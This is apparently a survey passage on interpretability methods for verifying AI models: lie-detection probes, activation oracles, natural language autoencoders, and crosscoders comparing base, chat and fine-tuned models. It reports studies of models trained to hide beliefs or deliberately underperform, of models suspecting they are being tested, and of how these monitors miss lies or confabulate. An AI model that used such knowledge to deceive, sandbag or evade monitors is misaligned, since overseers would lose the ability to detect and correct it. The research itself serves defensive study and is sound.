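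Safety researchers often want to detect lies, and a probe for lies needs a different label from a probe for truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on the same openings of factual sentences, such as "The blue whale is the", after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The words are the same under both instructions, so such a probe can't be learning whether the sentence is true, and the paper concludes that it detects the intention to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) warns that instructions of this kind can also change a model's style, and a probe could learn to detect the change in style instead. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

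In the largest test so far, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute told 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models could answer correctly. All four lie detectors they tried worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex or that the models were deliberately doing badly at mathematics. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

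| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, fitted to honest and deceptive completions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe, which reads the activations when the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe's ability to rank lies above honest answers fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still carried some information about the lies, but the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary chat replies no longer separated lies from honest answers. A language model that read the subject's written reasoning did best, with 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

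Published scores can also be wrong. The Apollo probe's developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the code that set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Better access to a model doesn't necessarily make truth probes reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four large models. Reading more layers didn't always improve detection of kinds of lie missing from the training data, though using a larger probe did.

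### What agreement on old data guarantees

A short calculation shows how little a good score guarantees about new data. Let D(x) be 1 if the probe and the correct human label disagree about case x, and 0 if they agree. Write P(x) for the share of the old data that consists of case x, Q(x) for its share of the new data, and R for the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). Then

new disagreement = Σ Q(x)D(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] P(x)D(x) ≤ R · Σ P(x)D(x) = R · old disagreement

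If the probe was wrong about 1% of the old data, and no kind of statement is more than 50 times as common in the new data as in the old, the probe will be wrong about at most 50% of the new data. The error can get that high. Suppose 1% of the old statements contain "not", and the probe is wrong about all of these and right about everything else. If half of the new statements contain "not", and the probe still gets these wrong, it will be wrong about half of the new statements.

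To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% when R is 50, the verifier would need an error rate of at most 0.02% on the old data. Someone who checks n random cases and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate of 0.02% would take about 15,000 cases without a mistake. The labels would have to be equally reliable. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the original data included, as a fact, the debatable claim that humans have five senses.

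For a case that never appears in the old data, P(x) is zero and the ratio has no limit. If such cases make up a share z of the new data, and R is the largest ratio among the rest, the most one can say is

new disagreement ≤ z + R · old disagreement

A probe checked only on English sentences could still be wrong about every Finnish sentence. A sparse-autoencoder feature labeled "true" could fail in the same way, because its label also comes from a sample of cases.

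This is a worst case. If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to what has changed, the error stays near 1%, and probes often transfer well. But a verifier can't count on that, especially if the system itself influences which cases arise.

### Finding out why a label failed

When a truth probe fails on new data, it may have learned a feature that merely correlates with truth, while the model represents truth elsewhere. The early-layer probes that reversed on negated statements seem to be an example. Researchers test for this by shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction as it runs and checking whether its answers change as they would if it represented the facts differently.

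Levinstein and Herrmann explain why an accurate probe may not have found a model's beliefs. They imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own forecasts. Likewise, a pattern in a model's activations counts as the model's belief only if the model uses it.

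Ying and colleagues ran an intervention of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 factual questions. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. Pushing along the general direction, which detected every kind of truth, lowered those odds by about 7%. So the best direction for detecting truth may not be one the model uses. But the effects are small, and the general direction also captured some sycophancy, which may explain why pushing along it lowered the odds.

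Alternatively, the probe may have found the concept the model uses, but that concept isn't truth. A model trained on internet text might, for example, represent what most writers assert. Contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical examples that differ in one respect, can reveal this if they include cases where the two concepts give different answers, such as a popular misconception and its correction. If the probe labels the misconception true and the model also reasons from it, the model's concept differs from the human one. If the model reasons correctly and only the probe is wrong, the probe has found a correlate of the concept the model uses.

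The prompts about Alice were a contrast set, since her opinion often differed from the review. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, without representing her opinion. Another set in which Alice called the film "dreadful" could separate these explanations. Each contrast set rules out only the alternatives that somebody has thought of, and building one requires cases where people know the answer.

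The model may also have the right concept but store it differently in a new context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. General knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly stays the same. Pushing activations along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in the conversation, so an intervention that worked in one context needs to be tested again in another.

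Fitting a new probe in the new context tests whether the storage has changed. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the information is still there but in a different form. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compares probes trained on deceptive role-play with probes refitted to insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on everything shows that their earlier probes failed because they used the wrong direction, not because the information was missing. But a new probe may find a different concept that happens to fit the new labels, so it needs the other two tests as well. Fitting it also requires labelled examples from the new context, which a verifier may not have.

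These causes are hard to separate in practice, as the models with hidden beliefs show. Cooney and colleagues repeated the test about the user's sex with models that were following instructions to hide it. The Apollo probe was still near chance, so training can't be the main reason it failed on this test. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 with instructions and did worse only after training, which suggests training had changed something it relied on. The researchers had refitted every probe to each trained model, but they used examples of instructed lies. Fitting a probe to the trained lies might show whether the information was still there.

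It is also possible that the models weren't lying. To check that they held the hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues gave them tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's sex. The better of their two base models acted on the belief in 78% of these cases. But as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test models whose lies they can detect by some method. The test data leave out lies that no known method can detect, so the bound doesn't limit how often a probe would miss them.

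## Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders: asking models to describe their own activations

A probe answers only one question, and someone has to supply labelled examples to train it. A verifier who doesn't yet know which concepts a model uses would rather ask what the model is representing and get a reply in ordinary words. In the last few years, researchers have trained language models called activation verbalizers to do this. An activation verbalizer takes another model's activations as input and describes them in English, so nobody has to label its output afterwards. It is usually a copy of the model it reads, with some further training, so its description is a kind of self-report. Its main weakness is confabulation, meaning fluent but false claims about what it describes.

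### Putting activations into a prompt

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a film review as positive. They run the model on the review and copy its activations at three words from layer 18. They then give the verbalizer, which they call an oracle, the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks holds a place for one activation. While the oracle is processing the prompt, at its first layer, the researchers add the copied activations at those places. If hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at place i and vᵢ is the copied one, the result is

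hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow. The formula rescales the copied activation to the length of the oracle's own, so that activations from any layer are added at the same strength. For example, if hᵢ is (3, 4) and vᵢ is (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20. The formula shrinks vᵢ to (0, 5) and adds it to hᵢ, which gives (3, 9).

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle received activations from a short stretch of text and had to write the words that came just before or after it. The last task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text.

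Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four auditing tasks quite unlike this training. Three used the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It was also better than the earlier tools at identifying the user's sex. The fourth task used models fine-tuned to give risky advice about money, extreme sports or health. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt. It identified the kind of bad advice roughly as well as an earlier method that needed separate tuning for each task.

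These results are impressive because the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models and the secrets didn't appear in the text. But the researchers knew what kind of secret each model kept. For the secret-keeping models, they wrote two questions per task and used the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. A verifier who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't choose a question this way.

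### Right answers that don't come from the activations

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a report on research supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, describes two ways an oracle can answer correctly without reading from the activations what it appears to read. First, it may reconstruct nearby text, which it was trained to do on around 600,000 examples. If the model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have recovered the phrase and guessed the uncertainty. Second, the oracle is itself a language model and may answer from its own knowledge.

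Chinese models that censor political subjects illustrate the second problem. The researchers asked an oracle whether such a model was hiding information about Tiananmen Square and two other subjects. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 tests when given the model's activations, and in 7 of 9 when given none. The oracle had started as a copy of the censored model, so it already contained the facts, and its training as an oracle seems to have weakened its own censorship.

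The researchers chose questions whose answers weren't in the nearby text, so that the oracle couldn't answer by reconstructing that text. They gave the model arithmetic problems and, just before it replied, asked the oracle what number was coming. The oracle answered "the number 10" whether the correct answer was −8,369 or 138, and it made the same kind of mistake with 1 + 1.

In another test, the model received either a complete puzzle or one with a vital measurement missing. The researchers made it write the same neutral words after both versions and read the activations at those words. The oracle gave the same answer about whether anything was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing measurement. The test is well designed, but a probe fitted to the same activations would have shown whether they contained the information. The researchers did fit such a probe when they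 tested whether an oracle could tell that a model had changed its answer to please the user. The probe scored 0.77 and the oracle scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. But they tested the probe on its training examples, so its score is probably too high.

Many of the oracle's answers were also hard to check. Almost half of those about a set of reasoning problems were vague, such as the claim that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but absurd. When the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

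The oracle did much better at detecting a weak but constant influence. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, too little to change its replies noticeably, the oracle described the model as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea". Fine-tuning may push activations in a similar way, which could explain the good results on secret-keeping models. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to guard against this by using models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary conversation, so the explanation isn't certain, but it fits both sets of results.

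### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, 2026) introduces a method without that requirement, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must have contained a lot of information about the activation.

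The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one word's embedding. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, followed by a simple learned adjustment. Write h for the activation, scaled to a length of 1, z for the description and AR(z) for the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the average over many activations of

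‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the results as the fraction of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide the reconstructor's average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the reconstructor's error is 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.50, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

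Without further training, copies of the model wrote nonsense when they received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

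The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores rose. The warm start gets the verbalizer to write in English, and a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the summaries helps keep it doing so.

An NLA has an advantage over an oracle because nobody asks it leading questions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about the user's native language, so this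 is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal something new.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

A description could be right about what an activation contains and still name something the model doesn't use. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point.

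At a high enough strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on this model, although it worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

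The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may just have made mouse-related words more likely. In a second experiment, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push of the same kind. This is better evidence because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, but the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

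Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice but question Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' interpretation of it as a belief about reward. It could instead represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, and the same push would change the choice in either case. The difference matters to a verifier because a belief about what earns reward would also affect the model's choices in other tasks.

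### Descriptions of a model that suspects a test

Safety researchers particularly want to know whether a model thinks it is being tested, since it might behave better during a test than in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, generated a description of the model's activations at each word, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model's output never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary programming work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

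The measure also responded to interventions. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the number of transcripts counted as showing test awareness rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, that number fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they tried, though several of the changes were too small to be reliable.

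Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the numbers allow comparisons but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. A transcript counts as aware if the description of any of its 50 sampled words is flagged. If the method wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000, it would therefore count about 5% of transcripts as aware by mistake. The method can also miss awareness. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned the test in its own words more often than the NLA detected awareness, apparently because few of the 50 words fell near those remarks.

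These results show that some internal state distinguishes tests from normal use. Šekrst and Geld object that the results don't show what that state represents. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looked, or whether it was laid out like a benchmark question, would respond to all three changes the same way. The two labels in CoinRun raised the same problem. To separate "this is a test" from "this looks artificial", researchers would need realistic tests and genuine requests that look artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included some real traffic that resembled safety tests because it contained harmful requests or attempts to get round the model's safeguards, but this controls for only one of the alternatives.

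### Useful descriptions full of false details

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model has just read. Such claims are easier to check than claims about the model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring words. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as reconstruction improved.

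In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. False or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that 76% to 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Some of these claims may still be true of the activation. For instance, a correct claim about what the model is about to write would count as unsupported if the text so far didn't imply it.

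Yet the same descriptions are useful enough that another language model, seeing only a description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description got the name wrong, giving it first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell, but anyone reading the description would correctly gather that the text was giving someone's real name.

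### Identifying an activation without describing it

According to Šekrst and Geld, false details survive because the reconstruction test rewards descriptions that identify an activation, even if they give a false account of what it does. In their example, the first part of a description reports that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second explains that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, a verbalizer could replace the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would barely change. A verifier needs the second part because that is the part that might mention a goal.

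Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that a claim's truth does affect reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from the descriptions, deleting true ones damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest. All the claims in this test were about the text, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for claims about the model's reasoning.

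Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on a released NLA for the model Qwen2.5-7B. He scored each description by how closely the reconstructor could reproduce the true activation from it. In each of 40 conversations, he compared the verbalizer's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The verbalizer's description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change a single claim in that description, for example turning "trademark" into "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time. This estimate comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

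This happens because lightly rewording a description affects the reconstruction more than making one of its claims false. The rebuilt activation typically points 22 degrees away from the true one. Making one claim false increased that error by 0.06 degrees on average, whereas lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

However, Denamganaï's test treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one, and Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released verbalizer for the same model had no support in the text. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where even a perfect judge of truth would have had to guess, so the 60.2% could understate how well the reconstructor recognises truth. The small effect is still worrying for anyone trying to read a model's goals, because changing one word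 can reverse a goal's meaning, as when "prevent the shutdown" becomes "permit the shutdown".

### False words that carry true information

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. A related check detected topics known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Even if the real figure were several times higher, most specific claims would still contribute nothing to the reconstruction score.

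A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together might also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes would break a code that depended on particular words or their order. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. It fell further when rewrites removed contradictory claims. The researchers expected this, since such rewrites remove information, but the larger drop also means that some of the contradictory claims were helping the reconstructor.

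Dingeto found a different kind of code in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what every activation contained. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the object in a training story is a lamp. This is false, but the reconstructor can learn that "mirror" means a lamp. Codes like this appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto exposed them by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. False claims then mattered much less to the reconstruction, while true claims kept their effect.

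Paraphrasing and translation would probably miss such a code. If "mirror" is false, its French translation *miroir* is false too, and a reconstructor that can process French can decode it just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests are good evidence against codes in the wording but weak evidence against codes in the claims. A code in the claims is a working example of Putnam's scrambled interpretations, in which a word consistently stands for something other than what its readers take it to mean. Dingeto's models were tiny, and he attributes the details missing from the Qwen descriptions to their absence from the activations, not to a code. Nobody has shown that large models develop these codes, but anyone training an NLA could run the test with an independent reconstructor.

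### Whether the words come from the activations or the summaries

The verbalizer learned its vocabulary from summaries that Claude wrote from the text, without seeing any activations. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how much this matters by changing the summaries for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the verbalizer stopped including that sentence in its descriptions. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. The verbalizer therefore doesn't just repeat what the summaries contained.

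In another version, Claude deliberately wrote false summaries. The NLA trained on them explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one trained on honest summaries. But only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. For the NLA trained on honest summaries, that share was 21% after the warm start and later fell to 7.6%. These figures come from a small, fairly old model and aren't estimates for Claude.

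This suggests that the summaries largely determine what kinds of description the verbalizer can write, and the activation determines which one it writes. If the summaries had described texts using some other set of concepts, the descriptions would probably have used those concepts too, and the score might have been almost as good. So an NLA's use of human terms to describe a model is hardly evidence that the model thinks in them. However, even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 0.67 of the variance, so a few true words may account for most of the score in every version.

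Two groups have proposed changes to the training. Lek and colleagues point out that the standard score can ignore useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). The reconstructor's lowest possible expected error depends only on that average, so the error is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer receives no reward for it.

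In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now shows which one is the original activation. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the increase in false claims. It doesn't reward truth directly, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording.

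Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. While the model trains, small classifiers attached to it learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and training also adjusts the model to make those facts easy to read. A separate probe can then check a verbalizer's claims about them. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. It did almost as well when an adversary had edited the false claims to fool the reconstructor. The method can check only claims about facts that somebody chose in advance and stated in human terms, and the verifier needs control over the model's training.

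### What a model can put into words

A verbalizer would be most useful for concepts that people don't have, but it is also most likely to miss those concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models can't express some of their information in language. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when a hidden trigger appears in its input. It may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can find it in the activations. Their NLAs also leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. That remainder could be noise, or it could include concepts that have no English name.

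If AlphaZero could use language, an NLA for it might describe the concept behind the bishop's detour to g5 as "space", the nearest familiar word. The reconstructor could learn during training exactly what "space" meant in such descriptions, so the score could be high even if a human reader misunderstood the word. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar when two different models treated "lack" as a request for a short answer. A verbalizer and a reconstructor that begin as copies of the same model share all such unusual word meanings from the start.

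Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions to test whether the reconstructor still worked on text the NLA hadn't written. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, which suggests that the reconstruction doesn't depend much on exact wording. But the other model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which the NLA was also made, so the test can't rule out that the reconstructor relies on habits of wording the two share. Having people reword the descriptions would be a better test.

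A copy of a model might still have privileged access to that model's states, as people seem to have to their own thoughts. Some evidence for this comes from earlier research, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which found that models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a verbalizer may be more honest than the model itself. When asked whether it thought it was being tested, a model can work out a new answer from the whole conversation, or lie. The verbalizer receives only a single activation and is trained to convey as much of it as possible. Both arguments are plausible, but the second assumes that conveying an activation is the same as telling the truth about it, and the experiments with false claims give reason to doubt that.

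A fair test of privileged access is whether the copy can report anything that an outsider couldn't work out from the text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test of this kind, in which researchers found 2,300 places where a model was about to reconsider its reasoning and asked an oracle why. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that an ordinary language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. So the oracle probably read something that wasn't in the text, but not often enough for a verifier to rely on it.

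Human introspection is also less reliable than it seems. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. A later study found that people's reports depended partly on real internal evidence, and that misleading feedback had more influence when this evidence was weak. So self-reports have some value, but we can't tell which ones to believe by how fluent or confident they sound.

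The psychologists could tell that the explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of each choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly advise treating a description as a hypothesis and confirming it by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works best where it is least needed. Researchers could confirm the rabbit example by changing the rhyme and the Russian example by searching the training data. They have an independent record of a hidden goal only if they planted it themselves, as in one model that NLAs have helped to audit, and not if it arose in ordinary training.

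## Fine-tuned copies and training checkpoints: whether a translation stays valid

So far, each translation has been for one fixed network, but developers keep training their models. A verifier who has labelled one model's concepts may next receive a fine-tuned copy of that model. Starting again would take a lot of work, so it matters how many of the old labels still apply.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the verbalizers of natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, stay valid after a model is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then gave each copy's activations to the verbalizer trained for the original model. The table shows how often a description named that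 copy's secret word. The last two columns cover only text that all three copies of a model read.

| Model | "Moon" copy | "Ship" copy | "Snow" copy | Own word, common text | Another copy's word, common text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.9% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 19.4% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2% | 10.0% | 16.6% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

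The verbalizers can't have found these words by reconstructing nearby text, because the prompts contained none of the three and descriptions of the same prompt differed between copies. When the three copies of Gemma 3 12B read the question "What is the secret word in this text?", the descriptions at one position mentioned the moon, a ship and snow respectively. On Llama, the secret word appeared more often in descriptions of the user's message (21%) than in those of the model's reply (15%).

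So an unchanged verbalizer can still be useful on a fine-tuned copy. But the details were no more reliable than before, since the verbalizer also described the text as listing trivia about the moon or associations for "ship". The test was also fairly easy, because the original models presumably already had concepts for the moon, ships and snow, and fine-tuning only had to make one of them active in unusual places. The verbalizer might have no word for a concept that fine-tuning had created.

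### One set of features for two models

A verifier could check whether fine-tuning has created new concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on the original model and another on the fine-tuned one, then matching their features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this matching is error-prone, because autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one set of features for both models.

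Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied crosscoders to Google's Gemma 2 2B. They compared the base model with the chat model, a version fine-tuned for conversation. For each text x, the crosscoder receives the activations of both models at the same layer and computes one strength fⱼ(x) for each feature j. Every feature has a direction dⱼ in the base model and another, dⱼ′, in the chat model. The crosscoder uses these to rebuild the two activations separately:

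base: Σⱼ fⱼ(x)dⱼ + b

chat: Σⱼ fⱼ(x)dⱼ′ + b′

Here b and b′ are constants. Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active at once. If a feature is no use for rebuilding the base model's activations, the length of dⱼ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by

Δⱼ = ½[1 + (‖dⱼ′‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ′‖, ‖dⱼ‖)]

This is 0 for a feature that only the base model uses, 1 for one that only the chat model uses, and ½ if the two directions are equally long. Earlier work had found many features near 1 and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them.

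Minder and colleagues showed that many of these features were artefacts. The standard crosscoder keeps features sparse with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖), which can erase a weak feature. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the chat model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the loss. Including an amount u adds (0.2 − u)² + 0.5u, which is more than 0.04 for every positive u. The crosscoder therefore sets the base direction to zero, and a concept that both models have appears to exist only in the chat model. Under this penalty, the crosscoder can also hide a shared concept by rebuilding it from one set of features in the base model and another in the chat model.

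To detect both errors, the researchers rescaled each supposedly "chat-only" feature and measured how much it helped explain the base model's activations. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch of texts and doesn't penalise the length of directions, and most of its chat-only features passed.

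Some of these features had clear meanings. One represented the user stating something false, and another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" but much less to "When are people scared?" The features also affected behaviour. The researchers added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of a reply, adding the half of the features with the highest Δⱼ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. But over whole replies, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it rebuilt. A verifier who checks only the listed features could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

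Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning introduced from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. This limitation matters even more for translation.

### Following features through training

Fine-tuning usually involves much less training than pretraining, the stage that produces the original model. Larger changes might occur during pretraining, and researchers can study them because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

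In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Some features were present from the start and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31.

Most features that formed during training were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. That is a high share, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so a feature that appeared at that step could be present in at most 66% of them.

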